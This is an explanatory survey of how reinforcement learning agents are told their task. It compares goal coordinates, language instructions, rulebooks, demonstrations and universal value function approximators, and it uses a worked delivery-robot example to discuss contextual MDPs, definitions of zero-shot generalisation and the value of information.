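# Telling a reinforcement learning agent its task: goal coordinates, language, goal-conditioned value functions and demonstrations compared

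## What does it mean to tell an agent its task, and what counts as zero-shot?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most agents learn one task in one environment, such as a single video game or a robot arm lifting one kind of object. To attempt a task it never trained on, an agent needs some information about what that task is. This may be a pair of coordinates, a sentence, a reward function, a written set of rules or a recording of an expert at work. These differ in how much effort they take to produce and how much they reveal about the environment, and those that take more effort need not reveal more. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that expert demonstrations take more effort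 to produce than written descriptions and give the agent less information.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a delivery robot must carry a parcel to one of four rooms, each equally likely to be the right one. Two doors lead to the rooms, but only one is open. Each door is equally likely to be the open one, and the robot cannot see which it is. The robot may deliver only once. A correct delivery earns a reward of 10, and every step subtracts 1. The trip takes 4 steps if the robot goes straight through the open door, or 10 if it tries the wrong door first.

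RL researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ingredients. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands and whether it still holds the parcel. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, such as stepping north or handing over the parcel. The *dynamics*, or transition function, give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A closed door is part of the dynamics, since pushing against it leaves the robot where it was. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a single delivery attempt, and another distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next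 state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

A *policy*, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With no discount (γ = 1), a correct delivery straight through the open door has a return of 10 − 4 = 6. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows that policy. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

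Often the agent sees only part of the state, called the *observation*, and the problem is then "partially observable". The robot sees where it stands but not which door is open. A policy with memory can partly compensate because it acts on the whole history of observations. After the robot bumps into the left door, for example, the policy can send it to the right one.

### What a context can change

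The robot's problem has eight versions, one for each combination of the four rooms and two doors, and they are otherwise identical. A *context* is the set of parameters that picks out one version, and a *contextual MDP* is the whole family. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), using a website as their example. A visitor's age, location and device affect how the visitor behaves, but the site cannot observe them directly and has to infer the type of visitor while serving them.

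In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the environment starts each episode by drawing a context c from a distribution p(c), then draws a start state that may depend on c. The reward function, the dynamics and the observation function all take c as an extra input, and c stays the same until the episode ends. Formally, the full state is a pair (s, c), and the dynamics give zero probability to any transition that changes c. Each value of c therefore defines one ordinary decision problem. To test generalisation, a researcher picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing, trains the agent on the training set for a limited number of steps, and scores its policy by the expected return on the test set.

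Their recurring example is Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program builds every level from a random seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. Each game is a contextual MDP and each seed is a context. Researchers usually train agents on 200 seeds and test them on the full range. Even new levels of a familiar game are a demanding test. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, the agents needed as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones.

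A context can change everything about the problem except the set of available actions. Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 benchmark environments by what varies in them. Start states vary in 42, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19, with many environments counted more than once. Much of this pattern reflects convenience, since it is easier to rearrange or recolour a simulated world than to build one with adjustable physics. None of the environments varies only the reward. Varying the reward is awkward because someone has to decide how the agent will find out about it. If two contexts look identical but reward different things, no single policy can do well in both unless something indicates which context the agent is in.

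Reward and dynamics can also vary independently. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an empty grid in which the goal moves from the agent's right to its left. This swaps the rewards for stepping left and right but doesn't change where each step takes the agent. In the delivery problem, the room is part of the reward and the open door is part of the dynamics, so a message can describe one without describing the other.

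Treating the context as fixed for a whole episode is a simplification. The friction in a robot's joints, another example from Benjamins and colleagues, is constant over a few minutes but slowly increases over months of poor maintenance. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that researchers have treated context as a single, static, visible whole, and proposes separating what the environment imposes from what the agent itself brings about, which may change within an episode. The robot's doors are a simpler case, because whichever one is open stays open.

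### What the agent is told

The context determines the environment. The *task specification* is the message the agent receives about the context. Its *coverage* is how much of the context it reveals, which can be all, some or none.

In Procgen, a seed determines every detail of a level, but as Benjamins and colleagues point out, it has no semantic content. An agent given the seed 48,213 along with the screen image would learn nothing useful from the number. In the standard set-up, Procgen agents receive no task specification. They can manage without one because each game has the same aim on every level and the screen shows most of what else they need to know.

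Other agents are given only part of the context. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a self-driving car needs access to its destination to know where to drive, but it may have to infer some other conditions from what it senses on the way. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) sorts earlier contextual RL methods into those that assume the agent can observe the context and those that infer it from the history of interaction. The first papers already differed in this way. Hallak and colleagues hid the context, whereas in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) the learner observes it.

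The word "context" causes some confusion because Soemers and colleagues use it for the information that agents receive as input, while people who work on language models use it for any text in the model's input. Reserving the word for the parameters themselves lets us ask what a given message leaves out, which is the issue Soemers and colleagues emphasize. In their review of the literature, the usual messages fall well short of a full description: a few numbers for a robot's target position, a short instruction or hint, a goal state fed to a universal value function approximator (one network that estimates the value of any state for any goal), a handful of physical constants, or a recorded demonstration.

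The delivery robot could receive any of four messages:

- From a coordinate, the position of the north-east room, it would learn where to go and nothing about the doors, so two of the eight contexts would remain possible.
- From the instruction "take the parcel to the north-east room" it would learn the same, provided that it can connect the words to the place; a sender who happened to know could add which door to use.
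- From a rulebook complete enough to compile into a simulator it would learn which room pays, which door is open and what a step costs, whereas a rulebook with only the building's standing rules would leave all eight contexts possible.
- From a demonstration, a recording of an expert making this delivery with the doors as they are now, it could pick up the open door and the destination, but it would have to infer that reaching that room was the purpose of the trip, and it would see nothing of the other three.

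### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call an agent's success on a new task "zero-shot" when the agent had no practice at it. They disagree about what has to be new and about what counts as practice.

Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the environment is new. They call the problem *zero-shot policy transfer* and rule out both further training in the test environments and any data from them. Suppose the robot trains on six of its eight contexts and is then tested on the other two, which pair rooms and doors it has never seen together. It can't make a trial run before the test, but it can try a door, find it shut and go round, because Kirk and colleagues score the policy on a single episode and let it adapt within that episode. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes research on zero-shot generalisation in these terms, with agents that learn in one context and are tested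 in another.

*Zero-shot RL* means something else. The standard definition comes from *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022). The agent first learns a representation of how one environment works from reward-free experience. It is then given any reward function and must produce a good policy at once, using only elementary computations and no further learning or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a family of decision problems that share their states, actions, dynamics and starting conditions and differ only in the reward. For example, a robot might explore the building for weeks with the left door open and no rewards, then be told that the north-east room is worth 10. By then it would already have learned about the doors.

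Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a thermostat example to distinguish the two kinds of novelty. An agent trained to hold a house at 22°C faces a new reward if it must now hold the house at 18°C, and new dynamics if it must instead hold an office block at 22°C.

The two groups also rule out different things. Di Ventura and colleagues rule out fine-tuning and planning because both produce policies the agent had not already encoded. Kirk and colleagues allow planning, so an agent that plans during its first episode with a learned model would meet their definition. But they forbid data from the test environment, and a zero-shot RL agent has normally had a great deal of that data, though without rewards.

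Even within zero-shot RL, the definition of zero-shot isn't settled. Touati and colleagues call a method truly zero-shot if it receives the reward as an explicit formula, but few-shot if it receives a small set of states with their rewards, since somebody had to supply those samples. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much computation a zero-shot method may use. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard, "instant extraction", under which the computation needed to produce a policy may not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. A method that searches through its stored policies fails that standard, although many researchers would still call it zero-shot.

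Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) state in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that zero-shot RL is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where a policy should do well on its first attempt with no prior data. They also show that being good at one does not make an agent good at the other. They tested behavioural foundation models, which train without rewards and take a reward as a prompt afterwards, on a grid of coloured cells. Each cell has its own reward, and the experimenters can shuffle the layout so that any two cells may be neighbours. With one fixed layout, the agents adapted to rewards they had never seen, but their performance collapsed when the training data came from several layouts. An agent with no estimate of the current dynamics learns a policy for the average environment, and that policy does not work in any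 of the individual shuffled grids.

Performance suffered less on a simulated humanoid robot. Under familiar conditions, training across many strengths of wind and gravity raised the error in copying recorded movements to 132.7, from 117.2 for an agent trained without that variation. Adding a learned estimate of the dynamics reduced the error to 121.5.

### Why a demonstration fits neither

Language model researchers use "zero-shot" in a third sense, which has spread to RL. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) defines a zero-shot test as one that gives the model an instruction in words and no demonstrations. A one-shot test adds one demonstration, and a few-shot test adds a few. The model's weights stay the same in all three.

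Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, applied this usage to games. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of experts in 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. Before each test, they placed one to seven expert recordings from the same level in the model's input. They call this few-shot even though the model's weights did not change, and use "zero-shot" for the same model without a recording.

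Using a demonstration from the test game is not zero-shot under either RL definition. Kirk and colleagues bar all data from the test environment, which includes a demonstration recorded there, no matter who recorded it or whether the agent is then trained on it. In zero-shot RL, the agent is given a new reward function in an environment it already knows. Here the demonstration supplies states and actions but no reward function, and the four test games had unfamiliar dynamics as well as unfamiliar rewards.

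The recording requires prior access to the building, which the ban on test data is there to exclude. A competent courier must already have made the trip with the doors as they stand, whereas somebody who has never entered the building can write down a coordinate. The formalism of Kirk and colleagues doesn't capture this difference. It lets an observation depend on the context in any way, so one could treat the recording as an observation like a coordinate on the screen.

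It is harder to decide whether an agent given a written description still counts as zero-shot. The definitions in Kirk and colleagues' survey allow the agent to observe the context, but a footnote lists using "some description of the contexts" among the ways to relax the zero-shot assumption. A rulebook fits the ban on test-environment data better than a recording does, because it contains no trajectory from that environment. But if the rulebook specifies which door is open, someone must have inspected the test environment to find out.

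## When does missing information make zero-shot success impossible?

Zero-shot success is impossible only when the agent needs a missing fact and has no practical way to get it. An agent doesn't need a fact about its environment if the best action is the same whatever that fact turns out to be. The delivery robot, for example, can ignore the colour of the walls but not which room is the right one. Even when a missing fact does affect the best action, the agent may discover it in time or guess it from experience.

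### When no single policy is best everywhere

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes an informal rule for designing tests of generalisation: a single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification follows the equivalent rule automatically. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when brightened, so one classifier can label both versions correctly. Likewise, new background textures in a video game don't change the best move.

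Hidden changes in physics can make it impossible for one policy to act optimally in every episode. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that observes only the position and velocity of each joint, while gravity varies between episodes. Gravity affects how fast the joints accelerate, but a snapshot of positions and velocities does not reveal acceleration. The policy must therefore respond to the same snapshot in the same way under weak and strong gravity, even though the best actions differ, so it cannot be optimal in both. They suggest giving the policy whatever it needs to predict the best action. A designer can add the hidden parameter to the policy's input or let the policy use the history of the episode.

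Benjamins and colleagues proved a more general version. Any two contexts either share an optimal policy or have at least one "conflict state", which the agent can reach in both and where the optimal action differs. In their example, an action leads to a state worth 10 in one context. In a second context it leads to a different state, worth 1, and in a third it leads to the original state, but that state is now worth 1. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input, although in some families the observations already reveal the context.

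Failing to be optimal can be a minor problem, however. Irpan and Song point out that some policy still has the highest average reward, even if it isn't the best in any one environment. How much reward this policy gives up depends on how sharply the contexts conflict. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* calls contexts "overlapping" if one policy can do well in all of them without knowing which it is in. Contexts are "non-overlapping" if every memoryless policy that ignores the context does noticeably worse than is possible in at least one of them. The paper classes changes in gravity and mass as overlapping, so Irpan and Song's example breaks their principle but may lose little reward. Its example of a serious conflict is a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls in the opposite direction, where averaging the two correct finger movements gives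 no movement.

### Uncertainty left over from training

Even a message that contains all the information an agent needs is of little use if the agent can't read it reliably. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can use a hand-drawn map that clearly identifies the otter enclosure, or peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to peek.

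Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's own limited knowledge. After training on data D, an agent may still consider many environments possible. A prior belief about environments, updated on D, gives each candidate environment M a probability P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP, each episode starts by drawing one candidate from this distribution, and the agent has to act in it without seeing which one it is. If the prior is correct, then

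expected test return of π = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. An agent with limited training should therefore act as though part of the state were hidden, even in an environment where it can see everything.

This changes which behaviour is best. In one experiment, the agent had to label a picture of a garment, losing 1 point for each wrong guess and guessing until it was right. A standard RL algorithm learned to give the same label at every step, so when it was wrong, it repeated the mistake indefinitely. A version that tried the labels in order of confidence scored the same in training but did better on new pictures.

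Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a picture shows a coat and 20% sure that it shows a shirt. If it remembers its earlier guesses, it should guess "coat" and then "shirt", which averages 0.2 wrong guesses. Without memory, it does best by guessing at random each time, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its confidence in each label. It would then say "coat" two-thirds of the time and average 0.8 wrong guesses. If it always said "coat", it would never finish in the 20% of cases where the picture shows a shirt.

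Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are wrong in every candidate environment. For example, when the delivery robot has no information about the room or the door, it should stay where it is, as the calculation below shows, even though the right delivery would earn more in each of the eight contexts.

To test the idea, they trained four policies on overlapping random samples of Procgen's 200 training levels and penalised each policy for disagreeing with the combined policy. On new levels, their method outperformed PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in three of four games and did about equally well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. The four-policy method avoided this decline, even though four policies only very roughly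 approximate the full range of possibilities.

### When a good policy exists but is hard to find

Even if one policy is optimal in every environment, training may not find it. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved that the search can be intractable even under favorable assumptions. In their hard case, all the environments have the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics. The rewards at any step differ between environments by only a small amount, proportional to 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. One policy is optimal from the start state in every environment. Each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the agent can query any state without travelling there.

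Despite all this, there are families of environments for which any algorithm needs on the order of

min(|A|^H, 2^d)

queries to find a policy that is nearly as good on average as the best simple one. More precisely, the algorithm must have at least an even chance of coming within 1/4 of the best linear policy, where returns run from 0 to 1. |A| is the number of actions, and d is the number of features that describe each state and action. With 2 actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about 10¹⁵ queries.

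In the proof, the shared policy is hidden in a tree containing every possible sequence of actions. Reward differences of about 1/H are small at each step, but they add up over H steps. If the rewards and dynamics differ by much less than 1/H, any policy earns nearly the same return in every environment, so the problem disappears. Malik and colleagues obtain the same lower bound when the rewards are identical and the dynamics differ slightly. Training can take just as many queries even when the agent is allowed to practise in the test environment and only has to learn to solve it much faster than from scratch.

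The search becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state rather than only from the start. If the environments also share deterministic dynamics, a simple algorithm can build the policy one action at a time, picking the action with the highest estimated value averaged over a sample of environments. The number of queries then grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

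The lower bound is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that typical families of environments are this hard. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that their positive result is far from practice. But their hard case suggests that a task specification could help if it were detailed enough for the agent to simulate its environment. Each environment is easy to solve separately, so the agent would not need a policy that worked for the whole family.

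### What a message is worth

The *value of a specification* is the best expected return an agent can achieve with the message, minus the best it can achieve without it. If G_c(π) is the return of policy π in context c, and m is the message, then

value = E_m[ max_π E(G_c(π) | m) ] − max_π E(G_c(π))

The outer average, E_m, is taken over the messages the agent might receive. Decision theorists call the whole expression the value of information. In both terms, the agent can use memory, so they already account for anything it can find out during the episode.

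The delivery robot earns 0 if it stays put. If it picks a room at random, it is right a quarter of the time, so the reward of 10 is worth 2.5 on average. If it picks a door at random, the trip subtracts 4 or 10 from its total, or 7 on average.

| What the robot knows | Information | Expected return if it goes | Best choice | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2.5 − 7 = −4.5 | Stay put | 0 |
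| The open door | 1 bit | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | Stay put | 0 |
| The right room | 2 bits | 10 − 7 = 3 | Go | 3 |
| Both | 3 bits | 10 − 4 = 6 | Go | 6 |

The value of a message depends on what the robot already knows, not just on how many bits the message contains. Knowing the door alone doesn't help, because the robot still shouldn't set out, but it adds 3 to the expected return of a robot that already knows the room. The two bits that identify the room also differ in value. If the first narrows the choice to the two northern rooms, the expected return from going is 5 − 7 = −2, so the robot stays put and the bit adds nothing. The second bit raises the expected return to 3.

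The value of knowing the door also depends on the reward for a correct delivery. If that reward were 40 instead of 10, a robot with no information could expect 10 − 7 = 3 from a random attempt, and one that knew the door could expect 10 − 4 = 6. Knowing the door would then be worth 3 even to a robot that didn't know which room was right.

Benjamins and colleagues use a related measure called the *optimality gap*, which is how far a policy's return falls below the best possible return in each context, averaged over contexts. For the best uninformed policy, this gap equals the value of a complete specification, which is 6 in the robot's case. In theory, no message can have a negative value, since an ideal agent could ignore it. Real agents don't always ignore useless information, and some do worse when given more information.

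### How agents fill the gaps

An agent can sometimes observe what the message leaves out. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the context would improve a prediction of the next state from the current state and action. In one environment, a grid, a hidden wind pushes the agent towards a wall. When every position and every wind was weighted equally, knowing the wind improved the prediction by 0.871 nats per step (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the states that the agent actually visited, the improvement was only 0.077 nats. An agent in the open drifts downwind, so its position is a clue to the wind. Once it reaches the downwind wall, it can't be blown any further, so the wind hardly affects its next state.

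The figure fell from 1.006 to 0.109 in another environment, where one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point. In a grid where actions randomly fail, it started at only 0.062. Moving the agent in the windy grid to a random position every two steps erased most of the evidence and increased the value of knowing the wind from 0.078 to 0.723. These agents acted at random, and Smirnov and colleagues measured predictions rather than rewards. Still, their results show that a message can add little even when a researcher varies an environment's physics a great deal.

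An agent with memory can also explore, as the delivery robot does when it tries a door and has to go round. If the robot already knows which room to deliver to, trying the door adds 6 steps half the time, so a message about the door would save 3 steps on average. The robot can't find the right room by trying each one, because it is allowed only one delivery.

A common method for learning from exploration is to train a *context encoder*, a network that compresses recent observations and actions into a few numbers that help predict what happens next. The policy or its model of the world takes these numbers as an additional input. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, added an encoder to DreamerV3, an agent that practises in episodes generated by its own model of the environment. In one test, the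 agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. When they changed one of the encoder's eight numbers, the model predicted a ball on a shorter string that swung faster. The encoder had learned about gravity and string length without being given their values.

Knowing one fact can also make it possible to infer another. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled delivery robot that senses its own speed and needs to estimate the friction of the ground. Its speed depends on both friction and load, so knowing the load makes the friction easier to estimate.

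Finally, an agent can rely on prior knowledge. If the left door was open in 90% of training episodes, the delivery robot should try it first. Its average trip would take 4.6 steps instead of 7, and a message about the door would save 0.6 steps instead of 3. This works only if doors in the test environment follow the same pattern.

Prior knowledge can also come from a designer. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) write that zero-shot generalisation from only a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. They trained agents in a single context but supplied the derivatives of the dynamics and rewards, which indicate how each would change with a small change in context. Their method estimates how each recorded step would have gone in a nearby context and trains the agent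 on the altered step. The error in the estimated values grows with the square of the distance from the training context.

In most of the tests, this worked about as well as collecting real experience in nearby contexts. It did better on a pendulum task when the target required a large torque, and worse for some directions of travel with a four-legged robot. However, the method assumes that the agent can see the context, that the environment changes smoothly with the context, and that someone knows the derivatives. It would not help with the delivery robot's doors, because they don't vary smoothly.

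### Does it help to tell an agent its context?

The early evidence was mixed. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library of familiar RL environments with adjustable physics, and used it in 2022 to compare agents with and without access to the context. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without telling it the length. It completed about 40% fewer episodes than specialists trained on one length each. Missing information may not explain the whole difference, because the single agent also had to learn 64 versions of the task.

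They then added the context to the agent's observations. This helped a simulated walking robot learn faster and perform better when the viscosity of its surroundings varied. But irrelevant information was a hindrance. Performance on the test contexts dropped sharply for the agent that saw the full list of parameters, and only the agent that saw just the changing parameter avoided such a drop. With a pendulum of varying length, seeing the context made no clear difference on average, and the uninformed agent did much better in some of the test contexts. The uninformed agent also did much better in CartPole when gravity and pole length both varied. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancelled out, so the agent didn't need to know about either.

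In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) added agents that infer the context. Their method trains the context encoder together with the policy, so the encoder learns whatever helps the policy act. The figures below give the area under each agent's reward curve during training, where higher is better.

| Environment | What varies | Context hidden | Context given | Context inferred |
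|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | Length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
| MountainCar | Engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |
| Ant | Torso mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 62,282 |

Ndir and colleagues expected the agent with the true context to set an upper limit on performance, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, it came last by a wide margin. It was far ahead on MountainCar, in which a car must climb a steep hill. The car's engine power could be positive or negative, and negative power presumably reverses the controls, which would make this a conflict like the one with the trackpad. The figures somewhat overstate the performance of the agent that inferred the context, because during training it could draw on earlier episodes from the same context, while at test time it had only the current episode. On MountainCar with engine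 powers outside the training range, the inferring agent did slightly worse than an agent acting at random.

More recent work has found larger benefits from inference. Röder and colleagues trained agents on the ball-and-cup game with gravity between half and one and a half times its normal strength, then tested them with gravity from a tenth to twice normal. They varied the length of the string in a similar way. Within the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the agent that inferred the context scored 0.372, compared with 0.278 and 0.227 for two agents that received the true values. They suggest that the informed agents had overfitted to the training values. All three scores outside the range are low, so inference reduced the damage from unfamiliar physics but did not come close to eliminating it.

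The advantage did not hold in every test. When the agents controlled a walking robot from camera images under unfamiliar physics, the best agent given the true context scored 0.777, and the best agent that inferred the context scored 0.758.

Performance also depends on how the context enters the network. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* tested agents on tasks that included reversed and swapped controls. Its method infers the context from recent experience and uses it to generate some of the policy's weights, so the same observation can produce opposite actions in different contexts. On unseen contexts, it beat agents trained across many contexts without any context input by 58.1% on average. It also beat agents given the true context, by 11.5% when they received it as an extra input and by 4.6% when they used it to generate weights. Some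 of the apparent advantage of inferring the context therefore came from using it to generate weights.

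## How does an agent act on a goal given as coordinates?

The simplest way to tell an agent its goal is to feed its policy a few extra numbers. Deisenroth, Englert and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Task Policy Search*, did this with robots that had to reach different target positions. An ordinary robot policy computes a motor command u from the state x, using learned parameters θ. Theirs takes the task η as a further input:

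u = π(x, η, θ)

The parameters stay fixed after training, so in any given state only a change in η can change what the robot does.

### A few numbers as an extra input

In the first experiment, a cart on a track had to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it at a chosen position, η. Deisenroth and colleagues trained one policy on five positions and tested it on 31, spread over 3 metres. For comparison, they trained five separate controllers, one per position, and used whichever had the closest training position to the target. These swung the pendulum up reliably but usually balanced it in the wrong place, at an average cost of 0.39 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Blending the five controllers' commands was no better (0.40), because averaging two good commands often produces a bad one. The single policy's cost was 0.33. It fell to 0.30 when training treated each target as uncertain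 by about 10 cm, which prepared the policy for a range of positions instead of five exact ones.

The second experiment used a $370 robot arm and a $130 depth camera. The arm had to stack blocks into a tower, and η was the next block's target position in the camera's three-dimensional coordinates. After training on the second, fourth and fifth blocks, the arm could also place the third and sixth. It needed only 80 seconds of experience. In a third experiment, an expert guided another arm through two racket strokes for each of three ball positions. The arm then learned to hit balls at other positions, each given as two numbers.

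These robots needed so little practice partly because everything they learned about their own mechanics applied to every target. Deisenroth and colleagues assume that the dynamics are the same for all tasks. The coordinates therefore specify only where the robot should go, and it has to learn from experience how to get there.

### Rewards for reaching a goal

A coordinate means nothing to an untrained agent. It learns what the numbers are for because its reward depends on them. Most goal-reaching research uses a reward like the one in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated robot arm moves an object to a target position g:

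r = 0 if the distance between the object and g is at most ε, and −1 otherwise

The tolerance ε is necessary because an object will almost never land on an exact point. Andrychowicz and colleagues allowed 7 cm for pushing or lifting a box, and 20 cm for sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach. Because the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeds, the quickest route earns the highest return.

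This reward is easy to specify because one formula covers every possible goal. But it gives the agent very little to learn from, since every failed attempt receives the same reward, whether the object stopped just outside the tolerance or never moved.

Another common version gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before, with a discount that makes late arrivals worth less. Suppose the delivery robot's discount factor is 0.9, and ignore its earlier rewards and step penalties. A room 4 steps away then has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, and one 10 steps away has a value of 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The value measures distance along the available route. The same room, with the same coordinates, could have either value, depending on whether the robot goes straight through the open door or tries the closed one first.

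### One value function for every goal

An agent with a value function for a goal can pursue that goal by choosing the action that leads to the highest value. The early approach was to learn a separate value function for each goal. Horde, a system from 2011, trained many of these value functions, called "demons", at once from a single stream of experience. A demon for reaching the kitchen could learn from a robot's trip to the office, because the robot might pass the kitchen on the way. But each new goal required a new demon trained from scratch.

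In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection with one network. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) takes a state s and a goal g and estimates V(s, g), the value of being in s when the goal is g. Nearby goals usually have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network trained on some goals may be able to estimate values for others.

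Each goal comes with two functions. The *pseudo-reward* R_g stands in for the environment's own reward. If the goal is to reach a particular state, it is 1 on entering that state and 0 otherwise. The *pseudo-discount* γ_g is the ordinary discount factor everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. A discount of 0 means that nothing afterwards counts, so the task ends there even if the episode continues. The value of taking action a in state s, for a policy that pursues g, is then

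Q_g(s, a) = average of R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) · V_g(s′)

where s′ is the next state and the average is over the states that might come next. One step from the goal, the best action has a value of 1 + 0 = 1. Two steps away, it has a value of 0 + γ · 1 = γ, and so on, which produces the powers of 0.9 in the robot's example.

Schaul and colleagues tried two designs. The *concatenated* network joins the state and the goal into one long input and outputs a value. The *two-stream* network has one part that turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another that turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Researchers call these lists embeddings. A simple function, usually the dot product, combines the two into a value:

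V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

The two-stream design allows a faster way of training. Imagine a table with a row for every state the agent has visited, a column for every training goal, and a value in each cell. Many cells may be empty because the agent never pursued that goal from that state. Here is a very small example:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| State 2 | 0.8 | ? |

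Suppose that the table has rank one, which means that every cell is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The numbers 0.9 and 0.8 for the rows and 1 and 0.5 for the columns reproduce all three known values, so the missing value must be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Goal B is worth half as much as goal A from state 1, and the method assumes that the same holds from state 2. This assumption could fail if, for example, a wall separates state 2 from goal B. The true value could then be 0.1, which could not be inferred from the rest of the table.

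Larger tables need several numbers per row and column, and each cell is then the dot product of its row's numbers and its column's numbers. Finding these numbers is *matrix factorisation*, the first stage of training. It uses states and goals only as labels, so it can fill gaps in the table but can't add a column for a new goal. The second stage trains one network to produce each row's numbers from a description of the state, and another to produce each column's numbers from a description of the goal. The second network can then produce numbers for a goal the agent has never pursued, using that goal's coordinates.

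### How well UVFAs handle new goals

Schaul and colleagues tested their method mainly in small grid worlds. In Lava World, the agent dies if it touches a lava block, and a door in each room leads to the next. With two rooms of 7 by 7 cells, two-stage training was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

They measured *policy quality* on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour. As they allowed more numbers per row and column, policy quality soon reached the optimal level, while the error in the values kept shrinking. Rough value estimates are enough for good behaviour because an agent only has to rank its actions correctly.

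*Universal Value Function Approximators* trained a UVFA on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room Lava World and tested it on the other half, where it reached a useful level of quality. This tested interpolation, since most of the test goals were close to training goals. A harder test used four rooms, with the training goals in three of them and the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality was 24%, give or take 8 points, which is clearly better than random but far from good.

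Even this result depended on the agent having already encountered states in the fourth room, though never as goals. The two streams shared some of their layers, so what the network had learned about states in that room could help it interpret goals there. Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, repeated the four-room test with agents that choose among skills lasting several steps. A UVFA designed for skills reached unseen goals in the fourth room in fewer steps than a standard UVFA. These agents also started their training episodes in any of the four rooms, so they too had encountered states in the fourth room before being given goals there.

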